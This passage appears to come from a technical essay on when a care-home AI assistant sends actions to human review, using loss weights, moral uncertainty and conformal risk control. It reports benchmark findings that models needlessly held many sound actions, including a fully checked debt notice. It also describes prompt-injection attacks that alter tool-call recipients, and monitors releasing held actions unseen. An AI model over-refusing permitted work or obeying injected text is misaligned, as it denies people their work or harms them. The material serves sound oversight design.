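The learned model's score does not measure C. A probability of 0.05 for *acceptable* describes how likely an action is to be wrong, and a trivial discourtesy can score as low as a theft. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which combines models built on different ethical theories, makes the similar point that a probability does not itself measure how much there is to be said for an action. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), the Act also separates likelihood from severity, defining risk as the probability of harm (D here) combined with its severity (C).

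Severity is the obvious first thing to weigh, followed by reversibility. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), a benchmark of how language models decide whether an agent's action needs approval, weights mistakes at 1, 2 or 4 according to how hard they would be to undo. These weights are meant for summarising test scores, and a home should not use them as losses. If the mildest mistake had a loss of 20, the worst would have a loss of 80, and the threshold for a savings transfer would be 0.0625 instead of 0.005.

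The number of people affected is harder to handle. If losses are added up, a badly timed newsletter that annoys fifty families, at a loss of 1 each, counts as worse than a reminder that causes one grieving man a loss of 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes contractualists, who look for norms that nobody could reasonably reject, as typically unwilling to let many minor claims outweigh one serious claim. A home that agrees with them could weight a disagreement by the largest loss to any one person instead of the sum.

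Consent can lower the stakes. A resident who knowingly risks her savings on her nephew's business has a better claim to be left alone than one who doesn't understand the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak argues that anyone deciding for another person should use that person's own attitude to risk, while Bovens argues that it is reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf. A coercive nephew can also pressure her into saying she consents, so the home should probably give more weight to consent she gave before he appeared.

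If waiting for a review causes a loss of w, the total loss from the review is c + w. For the late message, waiting until breakfast does as much harm as refusing, so w is 20 and the total is 25. Since D · C can't exceed 20, the assistant should never escalate that message unless somebody is awake to read it.

The developer is a poor choice to set these figures because residents and their families bear the losses. Article 7 of the EU AI Act is one model for how to set them. Legislators wrote the criteria that the European Commission must apply when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list. A home's board could likewise agree on criteria with residents and relatives, and leave the manager to score each type of action. The figures can be fairly rough. With a perfect reviewer, doubling C from 20 to 40 halves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125, which changes the outcome only for cases where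 D falls between those two thresholds.

### What models treat as needing approval

A designer might skip the scoring and let a language model decide when an action is serious enough for a person. SteerBench-Work tests this with 106 scenarios, each of which stops a workplace agent just before an action such as making a payment. Given the request, the proposed action and the evidence, the model decides whether to proceed or hold. Proceeding is right in 56 scenarios and holding in 50. Serdar and Mertayak ran 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting five times on each scenario and took the majority answer. The models wrongly held 28.1% of the sound actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

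Many of the wrong holds came from pairs built on public scandals. In one scenario, modelled on Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. In the paired scenario, the agent is about to send a notice to one person, with signed checks of the legal authority, the person's eligibility and due process. Of the 30 combinations, 24 still held it. All 30 also held a credit-limit increase with complete, signed fairness checks.

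The prompt may explain part of this. It instructed every model to ask a person when an action was, among other things, external, sensitive or costly, and a debt notice is all of these no matter how many signatures it has. Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings, but they rescored the answers using the majority labels of three other raters. This raised wrong holds to 41.1% and cut wrong permissions to 0.36%. It also shrank the gap in accuracy between the scandals and their harmless counterparts from 34.6 percentage points to about 4. The models therefore do seem to hold too much, at least those in this selection, which Serdar and Mertayak closed on June 8, 2026, but it is much less certain that resemblance to a scandal is the cause.

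Setting reasoning to high did not reliably reduce wrong holds. The rate fell from 80.4% to 44.6% for GPT-5.4-nano but rose from 14.3% to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Holding 28.1% of sound actions may be reasonable, because a hold only sends the action to a person. The care home assigns a loss of 5 to a needless hold and 1,000 to wrongly permitting a transfer. If half of all proposed transfers were unsafe, the average loss per transfer would be about 0.7 from needless holds and 5 from wrong permissions. If only 5% were unsafe, the figures would be 1.3 and 0.5. The same model could therefore be too lax for a home where many proposed transfers are unsafe and too strict for one where few are. More importantly, models did best on obvious, hard-to-reverse dangers and worse on low- and medium-stakes actions whose risks the evidence had already cleared. A stakes-weighted trigger would send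 those lower-stakes actions to a person least often.

### Fixed tiers or a continuous weight

A tier like the protected list is a simpler alternative to a weight, since it sends certain actions to a person whatever the value of D. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, lists the general advantages of clear rules, which are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. The last advantage matters for savings transfers, because no choice of words takes a transfer off the list.

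Lists also leave things out. Cabral argues in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that the Act's list of high-risk uses protects neither people's fundamental rights nor legal certainty for businesses, and that a test would have been better. In the care home, nobody would put fee reminders on a list of dangerous actions, so a tier would miss the reminder to the man widowed yesterday. A weight catches it if D is 0.8 and the loss from a wrong reminder is 40, because the expected loss is 32. Lists can also include too much. With a tier for all transfers, a nurse has to review even the £10 that a resident puts in a birthday card.

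Reviewers may stop paying attention if a tier sends them too much. Serdar and Mertayak cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may be right, but people who almost always approve may stop reading the prompts. If e rose to 0.2, the threshold for a blocked transfer would be 0.95.

For actions with very high stakes, tiers and weights give much the same result, because a threshold of 0.005 already sends nearly everything to a person. The home may as well put large transfers in a tier, which is easier to explain and harder to game, and use weights for everything else.

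### The paramedic

Both methods fail in some cases. Suppose a resident has fallen and hit her head, and a paramedic messages the assistant to ask whether she takes blood thinners. A rule forbids disclosing health data to outsiders, but the learned model scores disclosure at 0.9. The only nurse on duty is busy with another resident.

Suppose a wrong refusal does 1,000 units of harm and a wrong disclosure, to an impostor, does 200. The reviewer again errs 5% of the time. Delay harms the resident only if the paramedic is genuine, by 30 units if the nurse answers in one minute and 300 if she takes ten.

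| Choice | Expected loss at D = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 900 |
| Ask, with an answer in ten minutes | 321 |
| Ask, with an answer in one minute | 78 |
| Disclose at once | 20 |

A tier for health data sends the request to the nurse, and so does the stakes-weighted trigger, since a review is far better than refusing. Both leave out the best option, immediate disclosure, because they only compare the default of refusing with a review. When disclosure is included and the nurse answers in one minute, the assistant should refuse if D is below 0.016, ask if it is between 0.016 and 0.69, and disclose if it is higher. If the answer takes ten minutes, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.023 and 0.34.

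Immediate disclosure is risky because it lets the learned model overrule a rule with no person involved, and an impostor would try hard to sound like a paramedic. Writing the exception in advance would be safer. The assistant could release only medicines and allergies, and only after calling back through the ambulance service's published number, and a nurse could check the log afterwards. Those conditions don't depend on the model's score. The exception has to be narrow because one of the SteerBench-Work scenarios involves disclosing patient records to an employer, and holding the disclosure is right in that case.

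Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a similar case. A firefighting robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway five minutes ahead of the human crew. In the room on the right, a person has collapsed, and the fire will consume the room before the crew arrives. Four people live behind a closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has time for only one room and nobody to ask, so its designers must have decided beforehand how to weigh saving the person it can see against saving a larger expected number of lives.

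### Whether harms and broken duties share a scale

In the paramedic example, an injury counts as a loss of 1,000 and a breach of confidence as a loss of 200. If an impostor learned about the blood thinners but never used the information, nobody would be hurt, yet many people would think the home had wronged the resident. Using a single loss figure assumes that this kind of wrong can be measured in the same units as an injury.

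MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a way of doing this. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its *choiceworthiness*. A person unsure which moral theory is right should choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, which is

Σ pᵢ · CWᵢ(a),

where pᵢ is the person's confidence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a under that theory. Suppose the home's board is 60% confident that only harm matters, which puts a wrong disclosure at 50, and 40% confident that confidentiality is a duty in itself, which puts it at 425. The expected loss is 30 + 170 = 200.

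One argument for this view is that it allows hedging. In an example MacAskill and colleagues discuss, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Two options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems best, although she is certain it is wrong. Asking a nurse is the same kind of hedge. The loss is always 5 more than from reaching the right verdict unaided, but asking avoids the larger losses from a wrong verdict.

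Another argument is that people often can't tell what kind of uncertainty they have. Someone may doubt whether a chicken counts as a person without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes anyone a person. It would be odd if the right choice depended on answering that first. A middling score from the learned model could likewise reflect either kind of uncertainty.

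#### Theories that cannot be compared

The most basic objection is that different theories may have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can kill one person to save five, and who is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or an absolute ban on killing the innocent. Expected choiceworthiness depends on whether four extra deaths are worse than breaking the ban, and neither theory provides that comparison. Some theories don't even have units of their own. Kantian ethics, for example, classifies murder and lying as wrong without making one ten times as wrong as the other.

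Philosophers have proposed several repairs. One is to start from what the theories agree on. Both views on the home's board could agree about how bad a night of worry is for a daughter, and the board could then measure everything else against that. This works less well the less the theories have in common. Another is to rescale each theory so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same. When there are only two options, this makes the stakes the same under every theory, so they no longer affect the decision and the more probable theory prevails.

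A better version equalises the variance of each theory's scores across all possible options. This requires a principled way to decide how much each of infinitely many options counts, which is hard to find in general. It is easier for a care home, which could use the requests in its own records. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method that scores options by their rank.

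A designer who rejects all such conversions could limit the probability of breaching a duty, regardless of how serious the breach would be. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* offers a principled basis for such a limit. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house, and suppose that keeping a promise is better, and breaking one worse, than anything the game could offer. If the probability that you promised is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some levels, so it is the only reasonable choice.

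A limit of 0.5 is far too lax for serious duties, as Tarsney acknowledges with the example of a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. Tarsney also concedes that making the limit depend on how serious the duty is pushes towards expected value, which brings back weighting by what is at stake.

A limit on the risk of each decision can also allow a large risk over many decisions. If the home accepts a 0.4% risk of wrongly permitting each transfer, the chance of at least one wrong permission in 200 independent transfers is 55%. One could reply that only the risk to each individual counts, but that view favours exposing many people to risks just under the limit over exposing one person to a risk just above it. Expected losses avoid the problem because they add up. The 200 transfers carry an expected loss of 800 whether the home considers them singly or together.

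#### Tiny chances of vast loss

The other main objection, *fanaticism*, is that an improbable theory can dominate the calculation if the stakes under it are enormous. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If an absolute wrong counts as minus infinity, Doug must not lie, and the same would hold for any confidence above zero that lying is absolutely wrong. If he also gives some credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, both options score minus infinity and the method gives no answer.

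MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny chances of vast outcomes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts, so the problem isn't unique to morality. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as only ranking options, which stops those theories from overriding the others. The Stanford entry describes another approach, representing an absolute duty with a finite number. If convenience can never be worth more than 100 and a breach of confidence counts as a loss of 1,000, convenience can never justify a certain breach, but it could justify up to a 10% risk of one.

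Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical, meaning that a theory held with very low confidence can decide the choice if its scores are extreme enough. In their example, the firefighting robot is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory that scores the left-hand room at −1 and the right-hand room at −2. It is 1% confident in a duty-based theory that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. They propose two alternatives, both of which send the robot left. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme scores at each end, up to a chosen share of confidence, and a weighted median takes the middle score.

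In a trigger for human review, the damage from fanaticism depends on which mistake is assigned a huge loss. A huge loss for a wrong permission leads to more reviews, each with a loss of 5, which is tiresome but fairly harmless. A huge loss for a wrong release is dangerous because it raises the threshold for asking about a blocked action. Suppose five board members put the loss from a wrong disclosure of health data at 100, 150, 200, 300 and 1,000,000. The mean is 200,150, which makes the threshold on D 0.91 in the paramedic's case, leaving aside the loss from delay. At D = 0.9, the assistant would refuse the paramedic without asking anyone. With the median of 200, the threshold is 0.016 and the assistant would ask the nurse.

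Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median also has a drawback. Once one theory has more than half the confidence, the other theories have no effect on the median, whatever is at stake. The board member who wrote 1,000,000 may know that one resident is hiding from a violent husband who has already posed as a doctor. The board should ask why a member gave an extreme figure before discarding it, and in this case should give that resident a separate weight.

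## Fitting the thresholds to labelled cases

The thresholds so far work only if D is an accurate probability, and on contested cases it often isn't. A home can rely less on D's accuracy by choosing the threshold from past cases in which people have judged whether the default verdict was right. D then only has to rank cases reasonably well. If it ranks them badly, the fitted threshold leads to more reviews, not more errors.

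### Labelling past cases

The cases should be a random sample of all requests in the assistant's log, including those on which the rule and the model agreed, because a sample of disagreements would leave out the cases where both were wrong. People then judge whether each proposed action was acceptable. They can also judge blocked actions, such as the late message, from the record.

The labellers shouldn't see either module's verdict. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators working alone matched a language model's labels 43.9% of the time, and those who saw its suggestions matched them 71.5% of the time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that five annotators agreed fully in 8% of cases without help, and in 38% when the interface had already highlighted a model's suggestions. If labellers saw the verdicts, their labels would make the home's modules look more accurate than they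 are, so the fitted threshold would be too loose. The labels would also hide cases on which people would otherwise disagree.

Labellers also should not know how a case ended. For *CORA*, a safety system for agents that operate phones, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge each step only from what the agent could see at that moment. If labellers know that the nephew later vanished with the money, the transfer looks obviously wrong, but a reviewer that morning would not have known. Labellers can reasonably be given anything a reviewer could have found out at the time, such as a nurse's account of the family.

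The home must keep these cases apart from any it used to train or recalibrate the model, because a model does better on cases it has already seen than on new ones. Feng and colleagues kept whole tasks together when they split their data, so that near-copies of a task could not end up on both sides of the split. The home could do the same by keeping all of a resident's cases on one side.

Fitting the thresholds also requires a definition of loss. The simplest is to give a case a loss of 1 if the default verdict was wrong and the trigger did not escalate it, and 0 otherwise. This counts missed conflicts and shared errors equally.

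### Conformal risk control, step by step

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing a threshold that limits the average loss on new cases. Suppose the home has 499 labelled cases and wants at most 1% of requests to end in a wrong verdict that nobody reviewed.

1. List the possible thresholds on D.
2. For each one, count the losses among the labelled cases.
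3. Add 1 to the count, and divide by the number of cases plus 1.
4. Choose the highest threshold, meaning the one with the fewest reviews, for which the result is within the limit.

With n cases and a limit of α, the condition is

(losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 499 cases and a limit of 1%, the home can accept at most four losses, since (4 + 1) / 500 is exactly 1%. Suppose the default was wrong in 22 of the 499 cases, with these results.

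| Threshold on D | Losses | (Losses + 1) / 500 | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 3.0% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.8% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.0% | 58 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.4% | 120 |

Of these, the home would choose 0.3.

The added 1 stands for the next request, whose label nobody knows. If that request comes from the same mix as the other 499, it is equally likely to be any of the 500, so its expected loss is their average. The home knows 499 of the losses and assumes the highest possible loss for the other. It may choose a more sensitive trigger than it would if it knew all 500 labels, but a more sensitive trigger never misses more cases.

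The added 1 also sets a minimum number of cases. Even with no losses, the result is 1 / (n + 1), which is 1.01% for 98 cases and 1% for 99. Fewer than 99 cases cannot support a 1% limit, so the assistant would have to escalate everything.

The method also works with stakes weights if the added 1 is replaced by the largest possible loss. Suppose the home wants an average loss of at most 5 per request, and the worst mistake is wrongly permitting a savings transfer, with a loss of 1,000. With 499 cases, the observed losses can add up to at most 1,500, because (1,500 + 1,000) / 500 = 5. One wrongly permitted transfer would use up two thirds of that. The method now needs at least 199 cases.

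The guarantee requires that no case's loss rises as the trigger becomes more sensitive. Counting every reviewed case as a loss of 0 meets this condition, but it assumes reviewers are always right. If the home also counted their mistakes, an extra review could replace a correct default with a wrong verdict and raise that case's loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the limit. They fix this by giving each case, at each threshold, the highest loss it would have at that threshold or any more sensitive one. With fallible reviewers, this could make the home's limit impossible to meet.

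The method can also fail when the checker and the model make the same errors. If five of the 22 wrong defaults had a D below 0.02, no threshold above 0.02 would meet the limit, and the assistant would have to escalate nearly every case to catch them.

### What the limit is a share of

CORA applies the method to an agent that taps and types on a phone. One trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, given the user's goal and the current screen. The agent carries out the action if the score is no higher than the fitted threshold. A second model examines the remaining actions and decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent think again, so an action that scores above the threshold doesn't always reach a person.

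In a test on 1,075 cases with a 5% risk limit, the fitted threshold was 0.952. The agent held back 10.05% of steps, and harmful steps that it carried out made up 2.42% of all steps. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 were all safer, with harm rates between 0.56% and 1.86%, but they held back 10.98% to 14.23% of steps. Fitting the threshold therefore led to slightly fewer interruptions but more harmful steps, though still within the risk limit.

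Fitting the threshold was more useful when the scores got worse. Feng and colleagues removed a safeguard that stops on-screen text from overriding the user's goal. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the rate of harmful steps let through was then 5.58%. The fitted threshold dropped to 0.378 and kept the rate at 4.19%.

In a further test, the harm rate at the fitted threshold was 5.67%, over the limit. The agent carried out 93.30% of steps in that test, up from 89.95%, so the second model had probably released some actions that the first had held. The calibration rule counts only actions that pass the first model, so it would miss any released by the second. If a care home lets a second model clear held requests before a nurse sees them, it should include those clearances when it fits the threshold.

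Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful autonomous actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those held back. A limit of 1% therefore doesn't ensure that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, although they write that it does. In the main test, the harmful steps carried out made up 2.42% of all steps, but about 2.7% of the steps carried out. The gap grows as a larger share of actions is reviewed. If an assistant sends half its requests to people, 1% of all requests is 2% of the ones nobody reviews.

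### Rare cases inside an overall limit

If savings transfers make up 2% of the home's requests, a 1% limit on errors across all requests allows half the transfers to go wrong, as long as everything else goes right. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p in a group that makes up a share p of the cases.

Rahman and colleagues study tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent sends an email or makes a payment. Text from a web page may influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient or the account to pay. They therefore give each field of a call a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and fit a separate threshold for each role. The score measures how much more closely a field resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request.

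Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit could allow violations in about 8% of target fields. In one benchmark, a threshold fitted to a 10% overall limit kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had changed. With separate thresholds and a 2% limit for targets, violations stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models.

In recorded agent runs, the separate thresholds cut successful attacks from 39.7% to zero, but they also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected flagged calls, and to 25.2% when it put back a trusted value instead. An agent that could replan after a block might do better.

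Rare roles also have too few cases to support a low limit. The researchers had at most 22 credential fields for fitting, and far fewer for some models, so the lowest limit they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% limit possible for the pool but guarantees much less for credentials alone. The home's 499 cases would include about ten transfers, which can't support a limit below 9%. The home could label extra transfers until it had at least 99, but keeping large transfers on the protected list is simpler and needs no threshold.

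A limit can also be too easy to meet when errors are rare. If 0.5% of requests involve a relative pressuring a resident, a 1% limit on wrongly permitting such requests is met even without any reviews. Rahman and colleagues describe a variant of their method that avoids the equivalent problem by fitting only on attacked fields. The home could likewise fit only on the 22 wrong defaults and limit the share it misses. A 10% limit would allow only one miss, since (1 + 1) / 23 is 8.7% and (2 + 1) / 23 is 13%. In the table, meeting that limit requires a threshold of 0.1, which raises the number of reviews from 58 to 120.

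### An average over many fittings

Even for a single kind of request, the limit holds only on average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average is taken over both the labelled cases and the new one. If a hundred similar homes each labelled 499 cases and fitted a threshold, their average rate of unreviewed errors would be at most about 1%, but many could exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp that an image model missed in gut scans. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

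*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a stricter method that gives each fitting a high chance of meeting the target. For each threshold, the method calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the observed errors. It starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it until that rate exceeds the limit. In the home's case, four losses in 499 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8% at 95% confidence. To support a 1% limit at that confidence, a threshold could have at most one loss in 499 cases. A threshold with no losses would need at least 299 cases, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

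Jung and colleagues had language models choose the better of two summaries or two chatbot answers. A cheap model judged first and passed the pair to a stronger model if its confidence was low. If the strongest model was also unsure, the system gave no verdict. To measure confidence, they prompted each model up to five times, each time with sample judgments simulating a different annotator, and averaged the results. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095.

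The experiment fitted the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs and was repeated on 1,000 random splits. The comparison method used GPT-4 alone and chose its threshold from the observed error rate, without allowing for chance variation.

| Task and target agreement with people | Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | Observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
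| Summaries, 90% | Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Trust or Escalate | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Allowing for chance made the target far more dependable and hardly changed how many pairs the system judged. This target also applies only to the verdicts the system gives, which avoids the problem with CORA's percentage. But the system gave no verdict on 37% to 44% of pairs, and in a care home someone would have to review each of those.

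In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design with newer models. If Jev's probability for its own verdict is below a threshold, GPT-6 decides instead. No human takes part, and the correct answers come from benchmarks. They aimed to lose at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything.

A threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance using 96 labelled pairs, sent 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. This gave 93.4% accuracy at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which was 92.5% accurate. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7 and lost 4.8 points on the harder of the two benchmarks, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs. In simulations, thresholds chosen from the observed loss exceeded the two-point tolerance 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels there were. Using a pessimistic estimate of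 the loss cut this to about 5% with 96 labels, and fitting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

Li and colleagues then ran the cautious version live on two new sets of questions, with 100 labels for each. Jev was weak on both, with an overall accuracy of 76.1%. The procedure chose thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 and sent 74% of the 570 pairs to GPT-6. Accuracy was 90.2%, the same as for GPT-6 alone. A home that fits its thresholds this cautiously should expect its nurses to see more cases if its learned model is worse.

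### When the requests change

The guarantee assumes that new requests come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A new house rule, a model update or a scam that spreads among residents would break that assumption. Requests from one resident may also resemble each other, so 499 cases from twelve residents contain less information than 499 from different people. Rahman and colleagues recommend using one field per episode when an agent's run contains several similar fields.

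They also show that when the mix of cases changes, the expected loss rate can exceed the limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two mixes give to the same event. If it is 0.05, the expected loss rate could reach 6% under a 1% limit. Nobody running a care home would know the distance, so the bound mainly shows that even a modest change can raise the loss rate by more than the original limit.

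When conditions changed, setting a separate threshold for each role helped more than using the conformal formula. Rahman and colleagues fitted thresholds on some attacks and models, then tested them on eight new combinations. Role-specific thresholds met a 2% limit every time, whether the researchers had used the formula or simple tuning. A single conformal threshold for all roles met it only 57.5% of the time. The formula did help when the researchers refitted the thresholds on the new conditions. Thresholds set with it then met the limit 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for simple tuning.

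Refitting a threshold can bring missed violations back under the limit but flag too many harmless cases to be useful. When attackers stopped leaving the text they wanted copied in plain view, an old threshold let through violations in 4.8% of all target fields on average, and in 60% in the worst case. New role-specific thresholds cut this to 0.04%, but they also blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields because the score barely separated good fields from bad ones. The home should therefore label new cases whenever it changes a rule or updates the model, and should fix the score if reviews rise sharply after refitting.

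### Limiting reviews as well as losses

Conformal risk control does not limit how many cases go to people. *READY or Not* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, measures how much human review a policy needs before a cautious estimate of its reliability reaches a target. Across 496 policies, sending cases to people according to the agent's own signal meant reviewing 53.0% of cases on average. Sending every case the agent classed as indeterminate meant reviewing 48.9%.

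A home can put the limit on reviews instead. In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) fit several thresholds under several limits at once. Their system checks scores in order of priority, and the first to exceed its threshold determines the response, such as refusing to answer or adding a warning. Each response has a limit on how often it can be used. The method fits the thresholds one after another, aiming to let through as little harm as possible within those limits. The home could, for example, allow urgent calls to the manager for 1% of requests and ordinary reviews by a nurse for another 5%.

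If the home had only the nurse's reviews and capped them at 5%, the same formula would allow at most 24 among the 499 cases. Only the threshold of 0.8 in the table meets that limit, and its result for losses is 3.0%. The home therefore can't meet both a 1% limit on losses and a 5% limit on reviews with its present rules and model. It is better to know this before promising both, because tired nurses may end up approving whatever they see.

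### Which answer counts as correct

Every method above needs a label that shows whether the default was wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) collected reviewers' risk judgments on 125 actions by AI agents. Agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means many of the actions had no single correct label.

Suppose five people label four cases that the trigger did not send to a human, and that the default was to permit the daughter's request for daily summaries. The number of losses then depends on how the home combines the five people's labels.

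| Case | Labellers who would overturn the default | Majority label | Unanimous label | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late message | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fee reminder | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Savings transfer | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Daily summary | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |

Under a majority label, the transfer is as certain an error as the late message, and the summary is not an error. Over many requests this can hide a lot of disagreement. If 10% of the home's requests split three to two in favour of the default, the majority label counts none of them as losses. The full distribution counts each as 0.4 of a loss, which adds up to 4% of all requests, so a 1% limit on losses would send at least three quarters of the split requests to a person.

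If labels must be unanimous, only the plainest mistakes count, and the number counted depends on the size of the panel. If each labeller independently has an 80% chance of overturning the fee reminder, three labellers will all do so 51% of the time, and five labellers only 33%. Some designers would instead drop every case on which labellers differ, but the limit would then apply only to clear cases, which need a reviewer least.

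Two statistical studies support keeping the full distribution of answers. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows that a guarantee fitted to majority labels can fail badly when annotators really disagree, and corrects this by sampling from their answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that using the full distributions cut calibration error by 55% to 87% compared with a standard correction. A related method, which used one randomly chosen annotator's answer per case, came within 0.6 percentage points of using all the answers. That would greatly reduce the home's labelling work, since one randomly chosen nurse could label each case. The expected loss is the same as with the full distribution, because a case that two in five nurses would overturn has a two-in-five chance of being counted as a loss.

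Wrong labels matter more here because the formula allows so few losses. Li and colleagues had a person who could not see the labels or verdicts recheck 26 factual answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently judged wrongly. In 24 of them, the evidence did not support the benchmark's label. With a limit of four losses, five wrong labels could lower the home's threshold until nurses reviewed almost everything. The home should recheck each apparent loss and a random sample of the other cases. Rechecking only the apparent losses would correct errors in one direction and make the threshold too loose.

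As with the score m, the best target depends on who decides escalated cases. If a single nurse decides, the best target is the full distribution of labels. A 1% limit then means that unreviewed verdicts that a randomly chosen nurse would overturn make up at most 1% of all requests. The majority label is the best target for a panel that votes. The home could also add a stricter limit for unanimous mistakes, and 499 cases with no such mistakes would support a limit of 0.2%.

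## Counting missed conflicts against review volume

A limit on losses and a limit on reviews can conflict, as they did for the home with 499 labelled cases. Choosing between them requires putting missed errors and reviews on one scale and calculating how many reviewers each trigger needs.

### One day of 10,000 actions

Suppose a company runs the assistant in many care homes, and the assistant proposes 10,000 actions in a day. The numbers below are invented. Assume that the scores are calibrated, the reviewers are always right, a review costs 5, and the rule checker's verdict is the default.

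| Group | Rule | m | D | Loss if the default is wrong | Actions | Wrong defaults | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | Permit | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 8,000 | 80 | 800 |
| Ordinary transfers | Permit | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Borderline messages | Permit | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10 | 500 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Suspicious transfers | Permit | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 45,000 |
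| Late newsletters | Forbid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| Safe-return messages | Forbid | 0.90 | 0.90 | 20 | 50 | 45 | 900 |

Without review, 400 defaults are wrong and the day's total loss is 59,100. Suspicious transfers make up 0.5% of the actions but 76% of the loss.

In 90 of the 400 errors, the rule and the model gave opposite verdicts. These are the suspicious transfers and the safe-return messages. Each becomes a missed conflict if nobody reviews it. Another 110 are shared errors, with a D of 0.05 or less. The 200 wrong borderline messages fall between these two groups because the model only slightly favors the rule's verdict.

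The next table compares the triggers from the earlier sections.

| Trigger | Reviews | Errors caught | Missed conflicts | Loss from missed errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 90 | 59,100 | 0 | 59,100 |
| Confidence below 0.9 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 57,100 | 2,500 | 59,600 |
| D of at least 0.8 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 13,200 | 500 | 13,700 |
| D × loss above 5 | 1,100 | 100 | 0 | 3,200 | 5,500 | 8,700 |

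Reviewing all 10,000 actions would cost 50,000, only slightly less than reviewing none. The simulated gate on Reddit sent 21.4% of decisions to people. At that rate, the company would review 2,140 actions a day.

### Why the trigger that catches the most errors does worst

The confidence trigger catches half of all the errors but still costs more than doing nothing. It selects only borderline messages, where two in five decisions are wrong but each error costs only 10. Each review therefore prevents an average loss of 4 and costs 5, so 500 reviews produce a net loss of 500.

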